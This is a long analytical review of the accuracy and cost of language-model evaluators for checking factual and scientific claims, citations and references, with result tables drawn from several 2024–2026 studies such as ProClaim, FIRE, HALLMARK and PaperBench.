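Nobody seems to have repeated the six-grade experiment with models from 2026, so it is unknown how much better current models would do with reasoning or search. The closest result comes from a true-or-false test in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, and the researchers set a cut-off to turn its ratings into verdicts. Its macro F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini.

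GPT-5.4 caught 91% of the false or mostly false claims but also flagged 34% of the true or mostly true ones. Its macro F1 is almost the same as the 0.72 that Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, reached unaided with two grades. In the newer test 91% of the claims were false or mostly false, compared with 47% in the older one, so the similar scores don't show a lack of progress. They do suggest that a newer model alone won't make unaided fact-checking reliable.

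### What the evidence costs and what it buys

DeVerna and colleagues give no token counts, but Shukla and colleagues put the average PolitiFact article at about 900 tokens, which is a reasonable upper limit for a summary. A one-paragraph summary is probably closer to 150. At the prices used earlier, the evidence would add these amounts to the cost of 1,000 verdicts:

| Evidence in the prompt | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
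|---|---:|---:|
| Six summaries of 150 tokens | $0.09 | $7.20 |
| Six full articles of 900 tokens | $0.54 | $43.20 |
| One web search returning 8,000 tokens | $10.80 | $74.00 |

On Haiku 5.5, the search fee alone is over 100 times the cost of reading six short summaries. Using three summaries would halve the reading cost, and GPT-4o scored 0.89 with three. Summarising all 24,000 articles with Haiku 5.5 would cost about $4. The reporting behind them, which PolitiFact's journalists have been doing since 2007, is the expensive part of the database.

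No one has done that work yet for a new research claim, so the value of a search depends heavily on what is already online. Search gave GPT-4o about 500 more correct verdicts per 1,000 claims, at 2 cents per additional correct verdict with today's fee. With fact-checkers excluded, it gave Llama 3.3 70B only 48 more per 1,000, at about 21 cents each. A new research claim is more like the second case, and each additional correct verdict could cost even more if the relevant studies don't exist.

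A curated database could still be useful for research claims that people have already examined. It might hold retraction notices, replication results and an organisation's own past verdicts, and a small model could check each new claim against it for a fraction of a cent. The DeVerna experiment supports that use, although its test claims matched the archive word for word and real claims would be paraphrased. Claims with no match would need a different evaluator, tested on evidence that doesn't contain the answer.

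## Scientific claims with no search, one search or repeated search

A new research claim rarely has a published verdict, so the evaluator has to find the relevant papers and judge whether together they support the claim. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested how much searching this takes. They assembled 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases and compared evaluators that searched the literature once, repeatedly or not at all. One of the evaluators was their own system, ProClaim.

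Three of the databases cover molecular biology. ConnectomeDB records which signalling molecules bind to which receptors, SIGNOR records which proteins activate or inhibit each other, and ExTRI records which proteins switch genes on or off. The NASA Exoplanet Archive lists planets around other stars, and NUBASE lists properties of atomic nuclei. Each claim is one sentence, such as "CSK directly activates SRC", which is false according to SIGNOR. The gold labels follow the curators' decisions, so they may lag behind the newest papers.

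### One paper or the whole literature

Checking a claim against the literature as a whole is harder than checking it against one paper, because the evaluator must also choose which papers to read, weigh conflicting findings and decide when it has read enough.

Sixteen of the false claims concern planets or nuclear states whose existence scientists reported and later refuted. An evaluator that saw only the original reports would have good reason to accept these claims.

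A single paper can also be too little to establish a true claim. For each of the 406 claims from ConnectomeDB and SIGNOR, Ai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one abstract from the experts' references. Its verdicts matched the gold labels on only 60.3% of claims. When the model was given five abstracts from an ordinary search instead, its verdicts matched on 52.2%.

### From no search to a search loop

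In the main comparison, every set-up below used Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off. The model could answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain". Ai and colleagues count "uncertain" as an abstention, which never agrees with the gold label, so random answers would agree with it about a third of the time.

The one-search evaluator reads the top five abstracts and gives its verdict in one call. ReAct, a standard search loop, alternates reasoning with new searches for up to 20 steps and keeps all the results in the prompt. ProClaim also searches repeatedly, but a small model extracts the relevant facts from each paper and marks whether they support or refute the claim. The system stores these facts in a file outside the prompt, and a separate judge decides after each round whether they are enough. Claude Code and Codex, general-purpose agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, had the same paper-search tools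 but no web search.

The table shows agreement in percent, with the abstention rate in brackets.

| Set-up | ConnectomeDB | SIGNOR | ExTRI | NASA | NUBASE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 53 (25) | 63 (26) | 21 (66) | 7 (89) | 5 (95) |
| Five abstracts | 48 (12) | 66 (10) | 60 (6) | 36 (55) | 13 (32) |
| ReAct | 70 (8) | 78 (10) | 74 (16) | 55 (39) | 18 (71) |
| Claude Code | 74 (5) | 83 (4) | 82 (10) | 55 (33) | 22 (65) |
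| Codex | 74 (3) | 86 (4) | 79 (10) | 57 (28) | 19 (59) |
| ProClaim | 78 (5) | 80 (12) | 72 (14) | 66 (14) | 52 (36) |

Repeated search beat a single search on every database, but the gains over no search are partly an artefact. For ExTRI, NASA and NUBASE, Ai and colleagues removed claims that a small model answered correctly in all five attempts without searching, which automatically lowers the no-search scores. They also filtered SIGNOR's true claims this way, so the cleanest comparison is ConnectomeDB, where repeated search added 17 to 25 points. On NUBASE the filter removed only 7 of 84 candidates, so the score of 5% mostly reflects a model that had little knowledge of the subject and stated this in its answers.

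ProClaim agreed with the gold labels on 73% of all claims, compared with 68% for each general agent. About three quarters of that lead comes from NUBASE. ProClaim's lead on the other four databases combined is only about one point, and both general agents did better than it on SIGNOR and ExTRI. Someone checking biology claims would therefore lose little accuracy by using an existing agent.

### Why one search can do worse than none

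On ConnectomeDB, adding five abstracts lowered agreement from 53% to 48%. Abstentions also fell, so the share of wrong verdicts rose from 22% to 40%. Judging by the scores Ai and colleagues report, the model recognised roughly 40% of the true claims without searching and about 20% after one search. It became better at rejecting false claims, but mainly because it became more likely to reject any claim.

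The model treated missing support as refutation. If none of the five abstracts mentioned that two molecules bind, it tended to conclude that they don't. The instructions encouraged this by defining "refute" to include cases where a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate the claim, but five abstracts are not a thorough search. An evaluator limited to so few abstracts would probably do better if it had to answer "uncertain" when it finds nothing, though Ai and colleagues did not test that rule.

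The damage is easy to miss when agreement rises. On SIGNOR, one search raised agreement from 63% to 66%, but accuracy on the claims where the model gave a verdict fell from about 85% to 73%. On ExTRI, agreement rose from 21% to 60%, but an evaluator that always answers "refute" would score 61%.

More capable models have the same problem. The frontier model that did worse with retrieved documents than without them in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* was Claude Opus 4.8. Its accuracy on 63 general claims and 55 climate claims from social media was:

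| Evidence | General claims | Climate claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Second search if requested | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Chosen by people | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The samples are small, but a 43-point drop is too large to be chance. Allowing a second search recovered part of the loss on the general claims and none of it on the climate claims. The model used a second search for only 25% of the general claims and 31% of the climate claims, so it often answered from poor evidence, and searching again doesn't help much when the search finds the wrong documents.

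### Better papers and stored facts

ProClaim differs from a single search both in the papers it finds and in how it presents them. To separate these effects, Ai and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6, in one call, the evidence that ProClaim had gathered for 40 claims from each database. Average agreement was 36% with no evidence, 65% with the abstracts, 70% with full texts where available, and 77% with the extracted facts.

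Finding better papers seems to account for most of the improvement. Abstracts from one ordinary search averaged about 45% across the five databases, 20 points less than the abstracts ProClaim had found. The averages cover different samples of claims, so this breakdown of the improvement is approximate. Replacing the abstracts with extracted facts added another 12 points, bringing the score to 77%. The full ProClaim loop scored the same, so one call was enough for the verdict once the facts had been extracted.

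The extraction model was Qwen 3.5 9B, which is far smaller than Sonnet. This suggests using a cheap model to read the papers and a more expensive one to judge a short list of findings.

It is less clear that the facts need to be stored outside the prompt. When Ai and colleagues gave ReAct the same fact extraction but let the results accumulate in its context, it reached 63%, well below ProClaim. But ProClaim also had different instructions, a stopping judge and several times as much computation, any of which could have contributed to the gap.

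### Deciding when to stop

ProClaim's judge scores the stored evidence from 0 to 1 after each round. The system stops when the score reaches 0.8, or after four rounds. Ai and colleagues compared several ways of producing that score, again on 40 claims per database:

| Stopping rule | Agreement | Judge calls per claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed rounds | 65% | 3.1 |
| Random score | 70% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68% | 2.4 |
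| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 2.3 |
| Small trained judge | 77% | 2.7 |

The trained judge is a tiny neural network that takes ten numbers as input, including how closely the papers match the claim, how much they disagree and how often other researchers cite them. It learned from 279 biomedical claims in another dataset to give low scores when the papers were irrelevant or evenly split.

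Ai and colleagues report that this judge matched Sonnet (83% against 80%) and beat Haiku (74%). Those figures cover only ConnectomeDB, SIGNOR and NASA, the three databases where the trained judge did best. Across all five databases, its lead over Haiku shrinks from 9 points to 4. The fixed rule is also a weak baseline. It did worse than a random score, and it only told the agent to use all four rounds, but the agent often stopped sooner.

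With language-model judges, ProClaim tended to stop too early. On SIGNOR, Haiku's scores clustered near 1, and ProClaim stopped after an average of 2.2 judge calls, compared with 3.2 with the trained judge. But the trained judge adds more running time than its size suggests, because other models must process every new paper to prepare its ten inputs. This processing took about 40% of ProClaim's running time, compared with about 25% for the main agent, Sonnet.

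### Searching only when uncertain

A cheaper approach is to skip the search when the model can judge a claim without it. In *FIRE*, by Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), the model either gives a final verdict or runs another web search at each step. They tested it on 559 general-knowledge claims. With GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, FIRE cost $0.61 per 1,000 claims, including search fees. SAFE, which makes a fixed number of searches, cost $6.01 with the same model and had similar accuracy. FacTool, which writes several search queries at once, cost $9.23.

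On a separate set of 631 claims, forcing FIRE to search at least once or twice roughly doubled search costs without improving accuracy. OpenAI's o1-preview cost 766 times as much as GPT-4o-mini in model fees but raised F1 on false claims only from 0.67 to 0.69.

Written reasoning reduced the total cost of this system. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini not to write out its reasoning, model fees halved. But the model became less confident and searched more, so the total cost per 1,000 claims rose from $0.61 to $1.18.

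These savings depend on the model already knowing the claims. Ai and colleagues adapted FIRE to search for papers and ran it with Sonnet on their scientific claims. It scored 75% on SIGNOR, 73% on ExTRI and 70% on NASA. On these three databases together, it matched ProClaim with less than 1% of the input tokens. But it scored only 50% on ConnectomeDB and 8% on NUBASE, where it gave wrong verdicts on 80% of the claims and abstained on 12%. Most of those errors must have been rejections of true claims, since 77 of the 85 NUBASE claims are true. A stopping rule based on the model's own confidence works badly when the model confidently treats a lack of evidence as proof that a claim is false.

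The next table combines all five databases. Its costs are based on Ai and colleagues' token counts and the current prices used earlier, at full price without caching. The costs for the newer models rest on the assumption that they would use as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 did. Search fees and the cost of ProClaim's helper models are not included.

| Set-up | Agreement | Input tokens per claim | 1,000 claims, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000 claims, Fable 5.2 |
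|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 37% | 200 | $0.07 | $5.60 |
| Five abstracts | 47% | 2,000 | $0.28 | $23 |
| FIRE | 55% | 4,500 | $0.99 | $79 |
| ReAct | 64% | 128,000 | $14 | $1,090 |
| Codex | 68% | 276,000 | $29 | $2,340 |
| Claude Code | 68% | 279,000 | $30 | $2,410 |
| ProClaim | 73% | 739,000 | $81 | $6,500 |

The loops are expensive because they resend their whole history to the model at each step. Going from Claude Code to ProClaim yields 47 more correct verdicts per 1,000 claims, and each extra correct verdict costs about $1.10 on Haiku 5.5 or $87 on Fable 5.2. Most of the repeated text can come from the cache. If 90% of the input did, each extra correct verdict would cost about $0.32 on Haiku 5.5 or $20 on Fable 5.2. The Haiku figures assume that no single prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, the point at which that model's higher rates begin.

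ProClaim's helper models make up a larger share of the total cost as the main model gets cheaper. They used about 102 hours on A100 graphics processors, or 8.5 minutes per claim. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that adds about $284 per 1,000 claims, over three times the token cost on Haiku 5.5.

*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes Atomic+Search, a system that searches the web only for the uncertain parts of a claim. The system is given a claim and one document, and it splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words. A 7-billion-parameter checker then estimates the probability that the document supports each fact. The system accepts facts that score at least 0.80, rejects those at or below 0.25, and searches trusted websites for the rest. A language model combines the results and abstains if the web evidence conflicts with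 the document.

On 300 biomedical claims, Atomic+Search had an F1 of 66.7%, which fell to 62.0% when Vinod and Erk removed the search. Ordinary web search raised GPT-5 Mini's F1 from 61.8% to 65.8%, so the more elaborate Atomic+Search was less than a point ahead, well within the margin of error. Removing the step that splits claims into facts lowered Atomic+Search's F1 by 6.4 points, slightly more than the 4.7 points lost by removing search.

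Vinod and Erk report that the system searched for a minority of facts, but they don't give dollar costs or running times. Most claims could still need a search, because one claim can contain several facts. If two of a claim's five facts are uncertain, two searches at one cent each cost as much as nearly 90 plain verdicts from Haiku 5.5.

### Claims the literature cannot answer yet

Some research claims are predictions, for example that a new training method will beat an older one. Search can find related work but not the result, because nobody has published it yet. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two AI research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs came out after the main model's training data ended.

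Retrieval helped only when the model received enough detail. On 600 pairs of ideas, GPT-4.1 was right on 42.0% without retrieval, 38.8% with abstracts of related papers and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. A model that changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas counted as wrong, so scores can fall below 50%. The abstracts made the model favour older ideas. o3, a stronger reasoning model, was no better than guessing with the same retrieval system.

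Training made a much larger difference. GPT-4.1 with retrieval reached 77% after training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. On 45 pairs about language models, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts, a difference of seven pairs. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, it was right 21 times. Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The evidence for this large gain is therefore strong for published ideas but weak for unpublished ones.

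*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on an easier question, whether a planned experiment could test its hypothesis at all. It uses 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from machine-learning papers, with the results removed. The gold labels came from the soundness scores that reviewers gave the full papers. Twelve models judged each proposal, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict prompt to reject it unless the plan was clearly strong.

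| Evaluator | Sound proposals approved | Weak proposals approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of 12 models, standard prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, standard prompt | 76.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 74.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | 94.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 97.2% | 71.8% |

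On average, the strict prompt reduced approvals without making the models better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. The gap between the two approval rates was 18 points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one. The effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal with the strict prompt, while the gap for Opus 4.6 grew from 25 points to 39.

A larger model helped in some cases. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 had a gap of 39 points and its mini version had 27, but Sonnet did better than the larger Opus. Ho and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5 models from 2 to 35 billion parameters and concluded that size did not correct the bias towards approval. The largest approved more weak proposals than the smallest, but also far more sound ones, so the gap widened from 3 points to 12.

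Retrieval helped only slightly in telling sound proposals from weak ones. ScholarEval, which compares proposals with published work, approved 73.3% of sound proposals but also 65.7% of weak ones at its best threshold. Its macro-F1 on the same subset was 53.7%, versus 48.8% for the standard prompt without retrieval.

The reviewers had seen the results, so some of the weaknesses they penalised may not have been visible in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged weak. However, the models can recognise gross errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

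## Small and frontier models when the source is supplied

In the search experiments, much of the cost and many of the errors came from finding the right papers. Often the evaluator can skip that step because the claim comes with a citation and the user has the cited paper. The evaluator then only has to read the paper and compare it with the claim, so a more expensive model has less room to do better than a cheaper one.

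### The right passage matters more than extra effort

*Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) tested this with a tool for peer reviewers that checks whether the papers a manuscript cites support its statements. Four models judged 100 citations from Citation-Integrity, an annotated set of biomedical papers. Each model judged the citations twice, first with the passages annotators had marked as evidence, then with the top three passages the tool's search had found in the cited paper.

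| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy, correct passages | Accuracy, top three retrieved | Points lost to retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 nano, low | 59% | 54% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high | 65% | 58% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium | 62% | 52% | 10 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (550B) | 64% | 47% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 72% | 59% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 72% | 62% | 10 |

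When both models were given the correct passages, Terra beat nano by 13 points at low effort. Raising nano's effort closed nearly half of that gap, while Terra gained almost nothing from more effort. Larger models were not always more accurate, since the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron did no better than nano.

Retrieval errors lowered Terra's score by 9 to 13 points, and extra effort recovered at most 5. Terra's best score with retrieved passages (64%) is about the same as nano's best with the correct passages (65%). Spending on better passages might therefore help as much as spending on a better model. Mocan and colleagues say that Terra cost more but give no prices, so the cost of each extra correct verdict is unknown.

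With only 100 claims, most of these gaps could be noise. The 95% confidence interval on an accuracy of 72% extends about 9 points either way. Comparing two models on the same claims is more precise, but not precise enough to show that the 8-point gap between the best nano and Terra scores is real. If exactly one of the two models was right on 24 claims, for example, an 8-point gap would mean that Terra was right on 16 of them and nano on 8. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The differences of 1 to 5 points between Terra's effort levels are not evidence that effort level affects accuracy.

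The scoring rule had a larger effect than any change of model. The tool can answer "partially supported", which is not a label in the dataset, and in the table that answer counts as "supported". In a separate test of Terra on Citation-Integrity, counting it as "not enough information" instead lowered accuracy from 72% to 32%. The dataset's "refuted" class also includes oversimplified and weakly supported statements. "Partially supported" is a reasonable answer for these, but it is scored as an error under either rule.

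In the current version of the tool, Terra reads the whole cited paper, selects the evidence and gives its verdict in one call, without a separate search. On full papers, its top three passages included the annotated evidence 68% of the time, compared with 69% for a pipeline in which small ranking models chose the passages. The expensive model was therefore no better at finding the evidence, though it may still judge better when it reads the whole paper. At current prices, reading a 20,000-token paper with Fable 5.2 costs 16 cents, and reading three 100-token passages costs about a quarter of a cent.

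Having a citation also doesn't guarantee that the model will receive the source's full text. The tool found free full texts for 86% of references in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. Reviewers who tried it reported that for some paywalled papers it retrieved only the first pages and then answered "not supported". Changing the model wouldn't fix these false rejections, because the evidence wasn't in the prompt.

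### Eight judges with a 49-fold range of prices

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of AI-written research reports. Its pipeline extracts each claim and its link from a report, fetches the linked page, and has a model decide whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. In reports by frontier models, more than 94% of links worked, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

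In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used this pipeline to compare eight judges. They took one long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the source was relevant but didn't support the claim. Each judge made both decisions for 624 claim-source pairs, or 1,248 decisions in all.

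The paper gives costs as base-10 logarithms relative to the cheapest judge, so an index of 0.33 means 2.1 times that judge's cost (10^0.33), and 1.69 means 49 times. The table shows all the costs as multiples.

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance F1 | Relevance kappa | Support F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.0 | 0.851 | 0.52 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.46 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) |
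| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.64 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.54 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.34 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.46 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.32 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.55 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) |

GPT-5-mini did best on relevance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on factual support, which matters more for research claims, but its lead was only 0.04 and it cost 23 times as much as GPT-5-mini. All eight confidence intervals overlap, so this test provides little reason to pay 23 times as much for Opus. The overlap doesn't prove the judges are equally good, because they all judged the same pairs and a pair-by-pair comparison might separate Opus from the cheapest judge.

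Since 79.3% of the sources were relevant, a judge that called every source relevant would have a relevance F1 of 0.885, higher than six of the eight judges scored. Kappa is more informative here because it would be zero for such a judge, and GPT-5-mini still has the highest kappa.

Sonnet's poor relevance score may be due more to unclear instructions than to poor reading. Under the relevance prompt, the judge must also consider whether the source provides "supporting information", so a strict judge could reject an on-topic page for contradicting the claim. Such pages evidently count as relevant in the gold labels, since 79.3% of pairs passed on relevance and only 18.4% on support.

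### Similar F1, different mistakes

F1 treats a false acceptance and a false rejection as equally bad, so two judges can reach the same score in opposite ways. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.671 and 0.649 on factual support. About 115 of the 624 claims had real support, and GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of those, compared with 47% for GPT-OSS-120B. The other counts follow from these rates and the F1 scores:

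| Judge | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 of 115 (18%) | about 71 of 509 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 of 115 (47%) | about 12 of 509 (2%) |

The cheapest judge had the lowest F1 on support, but it let through about a sixth as many unsupported claims as GPT-5.4-mini. It could be the better choice for someone who wants to keep bad claims out and can have a person review the rejections, while GPT-5.4-mini would suit someone who wants to avoid discarding good claims. Leung and colleagues found that the judges' main weakness on factual support was rejecting supported claims. The judges caught roughly 86% of even the subtlest planted errors, such as a claim credited to the wrong person, and nearly all of the negated statements.

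The gold labels favour GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, the leading judges on relevance and support, because both were among the six models that drafted the labels by voting. A human reviewer then checked every decision and settled the 378 on which the models had disagreed. Leung and colleagues argue that the two judges' role in the labelling doesn't account for their conclusion about cost, because one judge is cheap and the other expensive. That is a fair defence of comparing the two with each other, but it doesn't justify their lead over the other six judges.

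On the disputed decisions, GPT-5-mini still had the highest F1 on relevance, at 0.832. On support, Opus fell to 0.672, and GPT-5.4-mini, which had not helped draft the labels, scored highest at 0.780. The small advantage of the most expensive judge may therefore come partly from how the labels were drafted.

All the claims also came from a single report. The 624 pairs therefore share topics and a writing style, but the confidence intervals treat them as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Many of the claims resemble encyclopedia entries. Research claims about effect sizes or conditional results may be harder to judge, and the gap between models could be wider on those claims.

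### References that may not exist

An evaluator may need to check that a cited paper exists before checking what it says. The evidence is in public databases, so this check may not need a language model.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, assembled 2,526 bibliography entries, some correct and others with one of 14 kinds of error, including invented papers, swapped authors and titles that are off by a word. They compared models working from memory, models that could make up to five lookups per entry, and a rule-based program called bibtex-updater, which compares each entry with several databases. These results cover 606 bad references and 513 good ones, with fees estimated from list prices in May 2026:

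| Checker | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Model fees per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-based program | 82.0% | 5.1% | $0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | $1.55 |
| GPT-5.1, program as a tool | 98.0% | 47.0% | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.1, database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | $5.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | $3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.6, program as a tool | 99.0% | 43.1% | $13.25 |
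| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | $5.00 |

Tools made the models 2.2 to 4.4 times as expensive. With tools, the models caught more bad references but also flagged more good ones. In runs from the same month, Sonnet's false rejection rate rose from 12.7% without tools to 43.1% with them. (The plain Sonnet row in the table is from a later run.) Because most references in real papers are genuine, that rate largely determines how many false flags a person has to check.

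The models tended to flag a reference if even one database had no record of it. Kim and colleagues reproduced the effect without a language model by matching titles in three databases. Flagging an entry when any database lacked it wrongly rejected 73% of good references. Flagging it only when all three lacked it cut this to 5%, but caught only 25% of the bad ones, since a wrong venue or author list doesn't affect a title match. The one-search evaluator for scientific claims made the same mistake when it treated five abstracts that didn't address a claim as a refutation. A user can address this problem at no extra cost by changing the rule for combining lookups.

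The rule-based program had an F1 of 0.880, just below Sonnet's 0.893 and Opus's 0.890, with far fewer false rejections and no model fees. Kim and colleagues exclude it from their ranking because they developed the program and the benchmark's error categories together, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

A fairer test used 341 references that ChatGPT had written on 42 topics and that other researchers had checked by hand. The program caught 92.9% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the good ones, while Sonnet caught 86.5% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The program caught only 3 of the 12 references that gave the wrong authors for a real paper.

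On the same references, giving GPT-5.1 the program as a tool was worth the money. The model alone caught 84.6% of bad references and flagged 28.5% of good ones. With the tool, it caught 97.5% and flagged 4.5%, though it declined to judge 22 of the 341 entries. The good references were journal articles that the databases covered well, so the model seldom had to interpret a missing record. Whether a tool is worth its cost therefore depends on how completely the databases cover the field.

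Running the program first and sending only its unresolved cases to a model worked better than letting the model call it freely. The program settled 882 of the 1,119 main entries and left 237 for Sonnet. Together they caught 99.0% of bad references and flagged 3.7% of good ones. If a forwarded entry costs as much as the average entry did for Sonnet with the tool, the fees come to about $2.80 per 1,000 references, slightly less than for Sonnet alone. Lail and Markham's escalation method failed because a small model's repeated scores barely revealed its errors. A failed database match is a much clearer signal that an entry needs another look. The combination's scores are also best read as an upper limit, because it includes the program.

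Smaller models did badly without a source to read. Haiku 4.5 flagged 44.4% of good references as fabricated, and four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters flagged at least 94%. The Qwen3 models called almost everything fabricated, usually with a stated confidence of 95%. Larger models could also do badly, especially on papers newer than their training data. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of good references from 2024 and 2025. An evaluator working from memory can't distinguish a fake paper from a real one it has never seen, so a cheap model isn't worth the savings here unless a lookup comes first.

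More reasoning didn't help much either. On a sample of 100 entries, Kim and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's limits on thinking and output in two steps. The cost rose from $1.34 to $2.62, while F1 stayed between 0.77 and 0.79. But when they limited GPT-5.5 to 256 output tokens, 66% of its replies were unusable, compared with 1% at 4,096.

A model's error rates can also change when the user changes nothing. Between May and September 2026, Opus 4.7's false rejection rate on the main entries rose from 7.2% to 15.4% under the same model name. Anyone who chooses an evaluator by its error rates will need to remeasure them from time to time.

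### Grading long and technical material

The supplied evidence can be much longer than a passage or a bibliography entry. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared five models as judges of AI agents' attempts to reproduce papers. For each criterion, the judge received the paper, the grading scheme and the ten most relevant files from the attempt, then decided whether the attempt met the criterion. The researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand to obtain gold labels.

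| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.59 | $8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.83 | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.78 | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.84 | 0.84 | $830 |

o3-mini was more accurate and cheaper than both o1-mini and GPT-4o. PaperBench has an average of 416 criteria per paper, so switching from GPT-4o-mini to o3-mini yields about 83 more correct verdicts per paper, at 70 cents each. Switching from o3-mini to o1 yields about four more, at roughly $180 each. The one-point gap between those two models was measured on only five papers, so it may be due to chance.

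Reasoning seems to have mattered more than size. The small reasoning model o3-mini beat the larger GPT-4o by 9 points at 55% of the cost. The two models also differ in age and training, so the comparison only suggests that reasoning made the difference. It agrees with the Qwen3 experiments, in which thinking helped most on maths and code.

These models are long out of date, but the token counts are still useful. An average paper required about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. At current prices and without caching, that costs $480 on Fable 5.2 and $6 on Haiku 5.5, or $30 on Haiku if the prompts exceed 100,000 tokens. Much of the input repeats the same paper and grading scheme for every criterion, so caching would cut the Fable cost substantially.

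Starace and colleagues gave their judge a precise criterion for each judgement. Finding an unknown error in a paper is harder because the evaluator must also decide what to check. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested this on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a critical error, about four fifths of them in maths and physics. Each of five reasoning models read every paper as a PDF and listed up to five serious problems in it. A model scored a hit if one of these problems matched the error the authors had admitted.

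| Model | Known error found | Reported problems judged real | Cost per paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 23.3% | $0.033 |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | 26.7% | $0.038 |
| o3 | 48.2% | 29.5% | $0.064 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 35.2% | $0.157 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 36.4% | $0.159 |

OpenAI's larger model was worth its price, but Google's was less clearly so. OpenAI's o3 found about 10 more errors per 100 papers than the smaller o4-mini, at 26 cents per extra error. Gemini 2.5 Pro found barely more errors than Flash and cost almost five times as much, though fewer of its reports were false alarms. It used over four times as many thinking tokens as o3 but found fewer of the known errors.

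Claude's low score was partly due to the file format. It reported no problems in 64.9% of the PDFs. When Zhang and Abernethy supplied the papers' LaTeX source where they had it, Claude's hit rate more than doubled to 24.1% and its cost fell slightly, while o3 barely changed. Testing a second file format is cheap and worth doing before paying for a larger model.

The hit rates depend heavily on which model judges the matches. Zhang and Abernethy used Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 as judges and required both to agree. Gemini alone credited o3 with finding 80.4% of the errors, while o3 alone credited itself with 50.2%. Gemini sometimes accepted matches too readily. It once rated a complaint about an unnumbered equation "extremely likely" to refer to equation 13, which the authors had named. Both judges ranked o3 first, so the top of the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

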